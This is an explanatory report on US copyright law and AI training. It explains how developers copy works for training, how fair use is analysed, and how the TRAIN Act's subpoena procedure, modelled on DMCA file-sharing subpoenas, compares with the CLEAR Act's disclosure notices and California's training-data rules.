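# Congress and AI training on copyrighted works: the TRAIN Act and the alternatives

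## How AI training copies works, and what Congress has been asked to decide

A generative AI model is a program that produces new text, images, audio or video resembling the data its developer trained it on. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers by running it over large amounts of data, which requires copying the books, articles, songs and pictures in that data. Copyright protects much of this material, and developers have often copied it without permission. US law is not yet clear on whether they may. Copyright owners have filed more than 150 lawsuits against AI companies in the United States, according to a survey cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026), a legal summary for members of Congress. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new lawsuits that month for the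 Copyright Alliance, a trade group of copyright owners.

### One novel's way into a model

In August 2024, Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over nine books, including Bartz's novel *The Lost Night*. *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the resulting decision by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives an unusually detailed public account of what a developer does with a novel.

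Anthropic first collected books, both by downloading pirated copies and by buying print ones. In early 2021 a cofounder downloaded Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books. The company later downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a shadow library (a website that distributes pirated books and papers), and at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. These downloads included at least two titles by each of the three authors. From 2024, the company bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages into one searchable PDF per book and threw the paper away. The purchased books included all nine of the authors' titles, among them *The Lost Night*.

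A third route, scraping, matters more for other kinds of text. Developers use automated tools to download web pages in bulk, or take them from an archive such as Common Crawl, which holds over 250 billion pages. Scraped material made up 82% of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3, by weight, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's study of AI training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). Pieces of a novel can enter the training data this way, through reviews and blog posts that quote it. Developers often describe such sources as "publicly available", but the Office pointed out that the phrase may mean only that something is on the internet, not that the owner agreed to its use.

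So there is already a copy before any training starts. Anthropic put the scanned and pirated files in a central library that it planned to keep "forever", including books it had decided not to train on. From there each selected book went through several more rounds of copying:

1. Engineers chose the books they thought best for a particular model and copied them out of the library into a training set.
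2. Software stripped out headers, footers, page numbers and other repeated text, which produced a cleaned copy. In some developers' pipelines, the Copyright Office noted, this step also removes the name of the author or owner.
3. Software then split the cleaned text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaced each one with a number from a fixed dictionary. Anthropic copied the resulting string of numbers again and again during training.

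The model is not involved until this stage. A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The U.S. Copyright Office illustrated training with a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* that opens "There are few people in England". Given "There are few", the model predicts the next token, and the training software compares that prediction with the word Jane Austen used. The software then adjusts the weights so that "people" becomes slightly more likely after those words. It repeats this for each token in the passage and in an enormous number of other texts. In symbols, for a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, … the software adjusts the weights to make the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) as large as possible, where p is the probability the model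 gives to the token that came next.

During training, the computer loads batches of text into memory, which makes further, short-lived copies. It is less certain that these count as copies under the Copyright Act, which requires a copy to last for "more than transitory duration". A federal appeals court held in 2008 that data held in a buffer for at most 1.2 seconds did not qualify. The Copyright Office thought that training copies may last long enough, depending on the hardware and software. The question matters little in practice, because the developer has already made many durable copies by then.

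It is harder to say whether the finished model is itself a copy of the novel. Google told the Copyright Office that no copy of the training data is present in the model. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, noted that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion take up about 4 gigabytes, while the images it was trained on take up around 80,000. No compression could fit all those images into the weights. But a model that can't store all its training data can still store one work, which is enough for that work's owner to have a complaint. Researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 on Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20%, and it gave each later word more than 90%. Grammar alone can't explain probabilities that high, so the model had retained the sentence.

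This is called memorisation, and its extent varies. Meta cited research that put the rate for one model at about 1%, but the training set held over 200 million documents, and 1% of that is a lot of text. The Copyright Office believes that copying a model's weights can infringe only where the model has retained a substantial amount of a work's protected expression. In the Bartz case, the authors argued that Anthropic's models held compressed copies of their books, and the judge assumed this without deciding it. Whether a model holds such copies also matters to other developers who build on it. Meta released the weights of Llama 3 to the public, and Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own models, which could therefore contain any text Llama 3 had memorised.

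How many copies of one novel does all this make? Anthropic conceded that it would be impractical even to estimate.

### The right to copy, and the fair use defence

Each of those copies needs a legal basis, because copyright reserves copying to the owner. *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works* first gives the owner the exclusive right "to reproduce the copyrighted work in copies", then lists rights to adapt, distribute, perform and display it. The owner is often someone other than the person who wrote the work, such as a publisher or a record label. Even in the Bartz case, two of the five plaintiffs were companies that the authors had set up to market their work.

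To make out a case of infringement, the owner has to prove two things: that it holds a valid copyright, and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. For training, the second is rarely in dispute. The Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments for its study, and most of those that addressed the point accepted, or at least did not deny, that collecting and preparing training data involves the right of reproduction. The real argument is about the defence. Fair use makes some unpermitted copying lawful, and the developer bears the burden of proving it. Courts decide it case by case on four factors that Congress wrote into the Copyright Act:

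1. **Purpose and character of the use:** a court asks what the copier used the work for, whether the use was commercial, and whether it was transformative, meaning that its purpose or character differed from the original's.
2. **Nature of the work:** copying a creative work, such as a novel, is harder to defend than copying a factual one.
3. **Amount used:** a court looks at how much of the work the defendant copied, and how important that part was to the whole.
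4. **Effect on the market:** a court asks whether the use damages the work's sales or its value, now or potentially.

Judges weigh the four fair use factors together and may consider other things as well, so having three factors in its favor does not by itself make a use fair. Judges have begun to apply the factors to AI training, but not all with the same reasoning.

### What the training question leaves out

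Two other disputes about AI and copyright tend to get mixed up with this one.

One issue is whether a model's output infringes copyright. A picture or paragraph produced by AI may infringe if the system copied an earlier work and the result is "substantially similar" to it. Disney and Universal, for instance, are suing the image service Midjourney over pictures of characters from *Star Wars*, *Frozen* and the *Minions* films. Copyright does not generally protect a style, so a story that merely sounds like Bartz's writing does not necessarily infringe. Copyright owners can also challenge training without alleging that any output infringes. The authors suing Anthropic never alleged that Claude had given a user an infringing copy of their books. Conversely, a developer could license every picture in its training set for training and still face a claim over an image that reproduces somebody's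 cartoon character.

The other dispute is about who, if anyone, owns what a model produces. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held in March 2025 that a copyrighted work must have a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision a year later. People can still claim copyright in their own contribution to a work made with AI. The Copyright Office holds that writing prompts is not enough, and an artist is challenging that position in court. The outcome of that case will not settle whether a developer needed permission to train.

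### November 2026 and the choices before Congress

On 17 November 2026 the Congressional Research Service updated its legal summary, which set out the arguments and listed options for Congress, including waiting for more court decisions, but recommended none of them. On 26 November, Newsweek published *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026). Despite the "will" in its headline, the article said only that bipartisan interest in regulating AI "might" prompt lawmakers to clarify the rules, and it reported no scheduled vote. So far there is only an expectation that the Congress opening in January 2027 will take up the question. The current bills belong to the outgoing Congress, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

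The proposals come down to five choices.

| Choice | What it would involve | Bill or paper behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure on request | A copyright owner could use a subpoena to find out whether a developer trained on its works | TRAIN Act (S. 2455 and H.R. 7209) |
| Public disclosure | Developers would have to disclose the copyrighted works they trained on to the Copyright Office | CLEAR Act (S. 3813) |
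| Liability for unpermitted training | Developers could owe damages for training on some or all copyrighted material | COPIED Media Act (S. 1396); AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (S. 2367); TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (discussion draft) |
| Leaving it to the courts | Congress would not legislate on whether training is fair use | White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence (March 2026) |
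| Licensing schemes | Owners would grant permission for payment, singly or through a collective body | Copyright Office training report (May 2025), which favours a voluntary market; White House framework, on collective bargaining |

The bills in the first two rows would not change whether training is legal. They address an earlier problem: an owner who does not know whether a developer used her book can hardly sue over it. Four senators, two from each party, introduced the TRAIN Act in 2025, and Representatives Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the House in January 2026. Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced the CLEAR Act on 10 February 2026, according to the Council for Innovation Promotion (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger intellectual property rights. Members can support more than one of these proposals, and some senators do. Schiff sponsors both bills,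 and Marsha Blackburn, another sponsor of the TRAIN Act, has also published the draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which is in the third row.

Leaving the question to the courts is not quite neutral, because the administration has taken a side. In its framework, the White House wrote that it believes training on copyrighted material is lawful, acknowledged arguments to the contrary, and said Congress should do nothing to influence how judges resolve the issue. In September 2026, the Justice Department then filed a brief supporting OpenAI in a copyright suit.

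The last row also includes the White House because it suggested that Congress consider letting owners negotiate payment collectively "without incurring antitrust liability". Rival publishers who agree on a price would otherwise risk breaking antitrust law. The U.S. Copyright Office was more cautious about legislation and recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now. It had reservations about a compulsory licence, which would let developers use works without consent in return for a set payment, and about an opt-out, which would let them use any work whose owner had not objected.

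The amount of licensing will depend partly on whether training is fair use. A developer that may lawfully copy a novel for free has less reason to pay for it. It might still pay for material that it cannot get any other way or that its competitors do not have, and the Copyright Office found that developers value licensed data for that reason.

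## The TRAIN Act: a subpoena for training records

The evidence that a developer copied a particular work is usually on the developer's computers. The Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act, or TRAIN Act, would let the copyright owner demand that evidence without filing a lawsuit first. Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, introduced it in November 2024. He reintroduced it in July 2025 with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri, both Republicans, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat.

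### The case its backers make

Backers argue that a right is of little use to owners who cannot find out when someone has infringed it. In *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act*, a background sheet on the 2024 bill, Senator Peter Welch's office wrote that owners have "no reliable way" to confirm whether AI companies used their works. Few developers publish what they train on, and no federal law requires them to, though some state and foreign rules now require partial disclosure.

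The sponsors emphasize different points. In *Welch Leads Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (2025), from Senator Peter Welch's office, Welch called the matter simple and said an owner should be able to find out whether a developer trained on her work, and should get paid if it did. Blackburn said Tennessee's musicians and artists could use the courts to find out and then seek compensation. Schiff promised creators a "direct pathway" to an answer and said he also wanted to keep American leadership in AI. Hawley accused AI companies of "stealing the works of today's creators". In a release from her office, Representative Madeleine Dean, the Pennsylvania Democrat who leads the House bill, said that creators have "no path" to know about such use. In *Congressman Moran, Congresswoman Dean Introduce Bipartisan TRAIN Act*, from his office, her Republican partner, Representative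 Nathaniel Moran of Texas, said the bill was about transparency and "not picking winners or losers".

Most of the organisations endorsing the bill are from the music business, but writers and actors support it too. The Authors Guild says authors have a right to know when somebody has copied their work into an AI system, and cannot enforce their rights without that knowledge. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, told Dean's office that transparency "is not a barrier to progress". The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, called the bill a "vital step". During the Academy's lobbying day in April 2026, more than 20 artists met Blackburn and Welch to support this bill and another on deepfakes, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (*Blackburn, Welch Hold Roundtable with Over 20 Artists*, 2026).

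Andrea Bartz and her co-plaintiffs found out what Anthropic had done with their books, so "no path" is too strong. But they had to sue to get the details, and a novelist who only suspects that her work was used may not want to spend years in court to learn whether she has a case. Shira Perlmutter, then head of the U.S. Copyright Office, told Senator Peter Welch at a hearing in November 2024 that this was "absolutely" a concern, his office reported in *Welch Leads Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (2024).

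The bill's backers don't entirely agree about what copyright owners would do with the information they obtained. Most talk about getting creators into court, but Tracey Armstrong, who runs the Copyright Clearance Center, a licensing body, supports the bill because owners could get the information without having to sue.

### How a novelist would use it

The U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), S. 2455, is a few pages long and would add one section to the Copyright Act.

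Suppose a novelist has published three books. She owns the copyright in the first and third, but signed the copyright in the second over to a small press in return for royalties. She finds her first book in a list of the contents of Books3, the pirated collection that Anthropic downloaded in 2021. She suspects that another company, which sells a story-writing chatbot, trained on the same collection.

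She may ask about all three books. The bill lets the "legal or beneficial owner" of a copyright use the procedure, and an author who gave up her copyright in exchange for royalties generally counts as a beneficial owner. She could also authorise someone else to ask for her, such as her agent or a writers' organisation. If she had written one of the books as an employee, however, her employer would normally own the copyright and she could not ask about that book. Although the sponsors talk about "creators", this restriction affects some of the bill's own supporters. Most SAG-AFTRA members could not use the subpoena for their performances in films and shows, because a studio usually owns the copyright.

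The company must be a "developer". This means it must design, code, produce, own or substantially modify a generative AI model, and must also take part in or supervise either the selection of the training data or the training itself. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, counts as substantial modification if it materially changes what the model does or how well it does it. So the company could still face a subpoena if it had built its chatbot on somebody else's model.

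It would have to disclose only the works it had used itself, though. If it had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 on a collection of short stories, it would have to disclose any of hers in that collection. To find out what Meta had trained the original model on, she would need to subpoena Meta as well. The definition also covers state and local agencies. It exempts noncommercial end users and seems to leave out organisations that assemble datasets but have no model of their own.

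Next, the novelist needs a "subjective good faith belief" that the company used some part of at least one of her books. The word "subjective" means the test is what she honestly believes, not what a reasonable person would conclude from the evidence. Finding her title in the Books3 list would easily be enough. A sincere hunch might also be enough, since the bill does not require her to give grounds. Her belief about one book also allows her to request records on all three.

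She then files two documents with the clerk of any federal district court in the country. One is the subpoena itself, already drafted. The other is a sworn declaration containing three statements:

1. She holds the required belief.
2. She wants the material in order to determine whether the company used her works.
3. She will use what she receives only to protect her rights.

The clerk must "expeditiously issue and sign" the subpoena if it is in proper form and the copyright owner has properly executed her declaration. No judge sees the request at this stage, and the clerk has no authority to ask whether the owner's suspicion is plausible.

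Once she has delivered the subpoena, the company must "expeditiously disclose" copies of any of her works it used, or records "sufficient to identify with certainty" which ones it used. This applies even if it used only a portion of a book. The bill expressly bars her from requesting anyone else's works, so she could not use it to get the whole training set. The company also would not have to disclose where it got her books or how many copies it made, although those facts could matter a good deal in a lawsuit. The bill is somewhat unclear about who chooses between copies and records. One clause seems to let the company provide either, while another requires it to provide whichever the subpoena requested.

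She must keep what she receives confidential. If the company has good reason to think she asked in bad faith, it can ask the court to penalise her under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which judges normally use against improper court filings. The court does not have to impose a penalty, and it is hard to prove that someone did not believe her own sworn statement.

If the company ignores the subpoena, the copyright owner can ask a judge to enforce it like any other, and the company would risk contempt of court by defying the judge. Failing to comply with the subpoena would also create a rebuttable presumption that the company "made copies" of the owner's work, which means that a court in a later lawsuit would accept this as true until the company disproved it.

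### What changed after 2024

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), which became H.R. 7209, has the same operative wording as S. 2455, so the two chambers would have no differences to reconcile if they passed the bills as introduced. The earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2024), differed in several ways.

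| Point | 2024 bill | S. 2455 and H.R. 7209 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | Anyone who "develops or deploys" a generative AI model | Developers involved in the training or its data |
| Fine-tuning | Not mentioned | Included if it materially changes the model |
| Noncommercial end users | No exemption | Exempt |
| Requests about other people's works | No express bar | Expressly barred |
| Confidentiality | No duty | Owners may not share the material without authorisation |
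| Bad-faith requests | No specific penalty | Court may impose Rule 11 sanctions |

Most of these changes help AI companies. The word "deploys" could have covered a bank that put a chatbot on its website without knowing how someone else had trained it. The express bar on asking about other people's works is more of a clarification, because the 2024 bill already described the records as covering works the requester was likely to own. The confidentiality duty is a bigger change, and it creates a problem.

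### What the bill leaves open

Suppose the company answers the novelist's subpoena differently for each of three books. It finds the first in its training set and sends her the file name. It finds 40 pages of the second, which somebody had posted on a website. It says it has no record of the third.

That last answer could mean that the company searched a complete index and the book was not in it, that the company deleted the data after training, or that it never kept an index. The bill does not require developers to keep records, though some people have read such a requirement into it. The National Music Publishers' Association said in the 2025 release that the bill would institute "precise record-keeping standards". Chen, a master's student in law writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, wrote that developers would have a legal duty to maintain a traceable record system.

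The bill might still encourage record-keeping indirectly, depending on whether a court decides that "we have no record" counts as a failure to comply. If it does, the presumption applies, and a company without records would struggle to rebut it, so developers would have a strong reason to keep an index. If it counts as compliance, the safest policy for a developer might be to keep as few records as possible. A company that already expects a lawsuit has a separate legal duty to preserve evidence, but a start-up that nobody has threatened may not. This seems to be the most serious gap in the bill, and Congress could close it with a sentence or two.

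The bill does not set a deadline either. It requires the company to respond "expeditiously", which the novelist might take to mean two weeks and the company six months. She could propose a date in the subpoena, as people do with ordinary subpoenas, and the company could object to a judge if it thought the date was too soon. A long delay could hurt her, because copyright owners generally have three years to sue and the bill does not pause that period while she waits.

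The presumption is also narrow, because the bill applies it only to the making of copies. IP Update's *TRAIN Act targets transparency in generative AI training practices* (2026), a law firm's summary, described it more broadly, as a presumption that the developer used the works to train its model. Neither version would establish infringement, since fair use is a defence to copying. Even if the company had ignored her completely, it could admit in court that it copied all three novels and argue that training on them was fair. A developer confident of winning on fair use might not mind the presumption much and would probably worry more about the risk of contempt.

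The bill also bars the novelist from sharing what she receives with anyone else "without proper authorization or consent", but does not specify whose. Taken literally, the ban could stop her from showing the company's answer to a lawyer, discussing it with other writers who might join her in a suit, or quoting it in a complaint, which is normally a public document. A judge might well let her file the answer under seal, and "authorization" could include a court's permission. Congress presumably wanted owners to use the records in court, since they must swear to use them to protect their rights. But the bill does not specify how they may do so, and it sets no penalty for an owner who leaks the records.

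### The piracy subpoena it copies

Welch's office describes the procedure as "modeled on the process used for matters of internet piracy". That process, set out in section 512(h) of the Copyright Act, lets copyright owners find out who is behind an anonymous account. Congress created it in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

Record labels used the subpoena to identify people who shared music online. By the early 2000s, millions were doing so directly between their own computers, through programs such as KaZaA. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the labels' trade group, could see the numerical internet address of someone offering songs, but only the person's internet provider could match that address to a name. In *Recording Industry Association of America, Inc. v. Verizon Internet Services, Inc.*, Ginsburg (2003) explained for the federal appeals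 court in Washington, D.C., that a copyright owner who wanted the name had to file three things with a court clerk: a notice identifying the infringing material and where to find it, a proposed subpoena, and a sworn declaration about its purpose. The clerk then had to issue the subpoena, without a judge or a lawsuit.

The TRAIN Act borrows much of this wording, including "expeditiously issue", but sets a lower threshold. The RIAA had already seen the songs on offer and needed the name of the person offering them. A copyright owner using the TRAIN Act already knows which company she suspects, such as OpenAI or Meta, and needs to find out whether it copied her work. Because she can't readily identify the infringing file in advance, the bill drops that requirement and asks only that she believe her work was copied.

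The RIAA served its first disputed subpoena on Verizon in July 2002, over a subscriber who was offering about 800 sound files. Verizon refused to name him and lost in the district court in January 2003. In June, the RIAA announced that it would sue individual file-sharers, and the numbers grew quickly:

- In July 2003 the industry had at least 871 subpoenas, and clerks were approving about 75 more a day, according to a news report quoted in beSpacific's *RIAA Goes After File Sharing Music Downloaders*.
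- In August the total passed 1,000, by the RIAA's own account to Senator Norm Coleman, as reported in InternetNews' *Senator Releases RIAA Subpoena Data*.
- By September there had been an estimated 2,000 since July and 200 lawsuits, eWeek reported.

Much of this work fell to the district court in Washington, which had to reassign clerks to the paperwork, according to Coleman's complaint in InternetNews' *Senator Launches Probe Into RIAA Subpoena Blizzard*. The courts' administrative office described the court as "functioning more like a clearing house". Coleman worried that the industry was frightening people who had done little or nothing wrong, though he welcomed its assurance that it was going after the heaviest users first. In a statement published by Verizon, William Barr, the company's general counsel and a former US attorney general, told senators that the process was "sweeping, invasive,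 unsupervised". Senator Sam Brownback proposed requiring copyright owners to sue before they could get a subscriber's name, according to InternetNews' *RIAA Settles 63 More Infringement Suits*.

In December 2003, the appeals court in Washington ruled for Verizon. A valid subpoena request had to include a notice identifying material for the provider to remove or block. The songs were stored on customers' computers, not by Verizon, so Verizon had nothing to remove, and without a valid notice the subpoena was invalid. The RIAA argued that Verizon could cut off the customer's internet account instead, but the court held that Congress had treated this as a different remedy from removing or blocking material.

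Another federal appeals court agreed in January 2005. By then, the cable company Charter Communications had given the RIAA the details of about 200 subscribers, after failing to get the order suspended while it appealed. Judge Bye (2005), in *In re Charter Communications, Inc., Subpoena Enforcement Matter*, noted that nothing had prevented the RIAA from using the information in the meantime, and sent the case back so that the trial judge could order the RIAA to return it. Judge Murphy dissented because she thought the majority had taken away a tool that Congress meant copyright owners to have. The Authors Guild and the Screen Actors Guild, which later became part of SAG-AFTRA, supported the RIAA in that case. The Authors Guild and SAG-AFTRA now support the TRAIN Act, which is based on the same procedure.

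The appeals court that covers the western states issued the third ruling in August 2025. A film company had the internet addresses of 29 Cox customers who it alleged were sharing its movie *Fall*, and a clerk in Hawaii issued a subpoena for their names. One customer wrote to the court that he had not downloaded the film and had forgotten to put a password on his Wi-Fi. The other 28 did not object, and Cox handed over their names. A magistrate judge who read the customer's letter was the first to raise the subpoena's legal flaw. Judge Christen (2025), in *In re Subpoena of Internet Subscribers of Cox Communications*, confirmed that the subpoena was invalid, for the same reason as in the Verizon case.

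None of these rulings would limit the TRAIN Act, because they all depended on the notice of infringing material, which the bill does not require. In these cases, clerks repeatedly issued subpoenas that the law did not allow. Providers disclosed more than 200 people's details in the Charter and Cox cases before an appeals court ruled that the law did not allow the subpoenas. In the Cox case, this happened almost 20 years after the first ruling, although the earlier decisions did not bind courts in Hawaii.

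There may be more cases that never reached a judge. In *Court Orders Unmasking Subpoena of Alleged Infringers* (2021), a post on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman called the procedure a "historical anachronism" and observed that it rarely leads to published opinions, because owners get the subpoenas automatically and most services comply. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warns that "copyright trolls" can use such subpoenas to find people and press them into settlements. That danger is plausible, but the court record shows legal error more clearly than fraud. The RIAA believed it was entitled to the names, and a district judge had agreed.

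### Objections to the bill

The tech industry group Chamber of Progress criticized the first version of the bill on 26 November 2024, the day after Welch's office announced it. In the group's *TRAIN Act Could Derail AI Innovation* (2024), Adam Eisgrau argued that Congress should wait until the courts had decided whether training is fair use. "We don't need new regulations for what may prove perfectly legal conduct," he said. Chamber of Progress calls itself center-left and says its corporate partners do not control its positions.

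Eisgrau has a point about cost. If courts decide that most training is fair use, developers would still have to answer subpoenas, many of which would not lead to a successful claim. But waiting for the courts has a drawback too, because they decide fair use case by case and can't rule on a novelist's claim until she learns enough to bring one. Disclosing training records also wouldn't determine whether the training was fair use.

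The lack of a judge's review at the start matters less for AI developers than it did for file-sharers, at least when the developer can afford a lawyer. Critics who object to that lack can fairly cite the Cox case, but piracy subpoenas sought information about a provider's customers. Cox had little to lose by naming 28 of them, and it did not object until later. A developer that received a TRAIN subpoena would have to disclose information about itself, so it would have good reason to check whether the request was valid. It could then ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena, as Verizon and Charter did.

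The number of requests could be a bigger difficulty. The bill sets no cap on requests, no charge for the developer's time and no rule against asking again for the next model. If one in a hundred of the books in Books3 led to a subpoena, a developer that had trained on the collection would receive almost 2,000, about as many as the record industry was estimated to have obtained between July and September 2003. Subpoenas for other kinds of work would add to that total. The American Society for Collective Rights Licensing, another endorser, represents more than 40,000 photographers and 17,000 illustrators, and a developer can't look up a photograph by its title as easily as a novel.

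Bulk requests could cost less to handle than this suggests. A record label or a writers' organisation might submit one long list of titles, and a developer with a searchable index could check thousands of them together. Its main expense would be building the index. A developer without an index might have to search a huge, messy collection again for each request, unless a judge agreed that this was too burdensome.

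Complying would be hardest for small developers, and the bill doesn't exempt them. Moran's office said it would help small businesses "without imposing new mandates", but a business that receives a subpoena would be required to answer it. Opponents might argue as EFF did against A.B. 412, a California bill that would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they train on. In Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible*, EFF argued that the necessary information often does not exist and that the burden would strengthen the largest companies.

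The TRAIN Act would be easier to comply with than a law requiring a complete list of training works, since a developer would only have to look for one owner's works at a time. A start-up that had fine-tuned a model on 5,000 documents could probably check them in an afternoon. A small company that had scraped millions of web pages would have a harder time. The sponsors could reduce the burden by exempting developers below a certain size, but that might exempt some of the companies most likely to have trained on a particular novelist's work.

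Some lawyers expect developers to object that their choice of data is a trade secret. An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, listed this among the likely criticisms, along with administrative burden and a chilling effect on AI development. A single answer would reveal very little, such as that the company had used two of the novelist's books. Thousands of answers combined could show which publishers or labels a developer relied on and which it had avoided. The confidentiality duty is meant to prevent this pooling, and a judge can restrict a subpoena to protect trade secrets. A large record label could still learn a lot from questions about its own catalogue. A stricter duty would protect developers' secrets better but make it harder for owners to bring a case together.

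The last objection is constitutional. The US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only actual "cases" or "controversies", and a TRAIN subpoena would use a court's power before anybody had sued. Verizon raised this argument against section 512(h). The district court rejected it, and the appeals court did not have to decide it. In the Charter case, Judge Bye raised two concerns without ruling on either. He wrote that making a clerk issue subpoenas might invade the judiciary's power, and that Charter had at least a "colorable", or plausible, argument that a subpoena requires a live dispute.

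The RIAA answered in its brief that the piracy subpoena was "tethered to an anticipated action" in federal court, and the federal government joined the Verizon case to defend the law. That argument would be weaker for the TRAIN Act. An owner seeking a file-sharer's name had to identify an infringement, so a lawsuit was the obvious next step. The novelist only has to believe that a company used her book, and she may be wrong or the use may have been lawful. On the other hand, a developer could defend itself against the subpoena, whereas the people whose names the RIAA wanted did not know that anyone was asking.

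A constitutional challenge would not necessarily protect a developer's records while the courts considered it. Verizon and Charter both had to hand over names before they won their appeals.

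## The CLEAR Act and existing laws that make developers publish what they trained on

The TRAIN Act is useful only to a copyright owner who already suspects a particular company. Another kind of law requires developers to report what they trained on, whether or not anyone asks. The main bill of this kind in Congress is the CLEAR Act, from Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis. California and the European Union already have disclosure laws in force, and the documents developers have published under them give some idea of what Congress could expect.

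### What the CLEAR Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026), S. 3813, would cover both the training and the release of generative AI models. Whoever used a dataset for either would have to send a notice to the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office. The notice must contain:

- "a sufficiently detailed summary of each copyrighted work in the training dataset"
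- the dataset's web address, if the dataset is publicly available online when the developer files.

The drafters presumably used "summary of each copyrighted work" to mean enough detail to identify the work, such as a title, an author and a registration number, rather than a description of its contents. The Register of Copyrights would set the form and content of the notice by regulation, so the Copyright Office would largely decide how useful the notices are.

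The bill counts a work as copyrighted only if its owner has registered it with the Copyright Office or, for sound recordings made before 1972, has listed it there. Copyright itself doesn't depend on registration, and few people register their blog posts or holiday photographs. Publishers usually register novels, so a novelist's books would probably qualify, but the short stories on her website might not. The owner of an American work has to register it before suing for infringement, but can do so after learning that somebody copied it. If the notice omits the novelist's unregistered stories, she may never learn that they were copied.

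For a new model, the notice is due at least 30 days before the developer first uses the model commercially or releases it. Commercial use inside a company counts, and so does a free release, so a university that posted a model online for other researchers would have to file too. The bill also covers existing models, however old. Their developers would have to file within 30 days after the Register issues the regulations. The Act would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the Register would then have up to 180 days to write the regulations, so notices for existing models might not be due until about 13 months after enactment. New models get no such delay, so a company that released one soon after the Act took effect might have to file before the Copyright Office had decided what form the notice should take.

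The Register would put every notice in a public online database. The bill doesn't tell the Register to check them, though, and leaves enforcement to copyright owners. If a developer used a registered work without submitting the required notice, the owner could sue in federal court, where the judge could:

- impose a civil penalty of at least $5,000 for each instance of failing to file, up to a total of $2.5 million a year for any one developer
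- order the developer to stop using the work in training or releasing the model until it files
- award the owner her legal fees and expenses.

The penalty would go to the Copyright Office to help cover its running costs, not to the copyright owner. It is also unclear what counts as an "instance." If it means one missing notice, a developer that never reported a model might owe as little as $5,000. If it means one missing work, a developer that trained on all 196,640 books in Books3 and reported none of them could owe about $983 million if they were all registered. The yearly cap would cut that to $2.5 million, which would do little to deter a company that spends billions on computers.

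The order to stop could hurt more, because a developer can't easily remove one novel from a finished model and might have to withdraw the whole model. But the developer could end the order by filing the notice, so even this remedy would mostly just make it file late.

The right to sue is also somewhat circular, because the novelist would have to show that the company used her book, which she was supposed to learn from the notice. If her book isn't in the database, she can't tell whether the company never had it or left it out. Developers' lists of their own training data deserve some suspicion. In a copyright suit, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, that it had used in training. A federal judge told its lawyer that the likelihood of Meta having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave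 Judge Doubtful*.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced an earlier version in 2024, as a member of the House. That bill already had the 30-day rule, the public database and the $5,000 minimum, according to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory, but it lapsed. Copyright owners' groups support the new version. Keith Kupferschmid, who runs the Copyright Alliance, spoke of an "urgent need for transparency" (Copyright Alliance, 2026). *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators' Work* (2026), from Schiff's office, says the bill would implement "ethical guidelines and protections", but the text contains no ethical rules, only the duty to file.

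### What developers have posted in California

California's A.B. 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 3111*, a developer must post documentation about its training data on its website before it offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free. This requirement applies to systems released since the start of 2022 and any substantial update to them.

The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that addresses twelve topics. These include their sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected and first used them, and whether it bought or licensed them. Another topic is whether the datasets contain anything under copyright, which a developer can answer with a single "yes" even if they contain trillions of words.

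OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* does roughly this, covering all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. OpenAI wrote that it uses "data that may be protected by copyright and data in the public domain", and that its datasets contain "trillions of tokens". It listed its sources as publicly available data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data (data generated by AI models), but it named no datasets. It also wrote that it first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021, which is puzzling because GPT-3 came out in 2020. OpenAI may have meant only the datasets behind the systems that the law covers.

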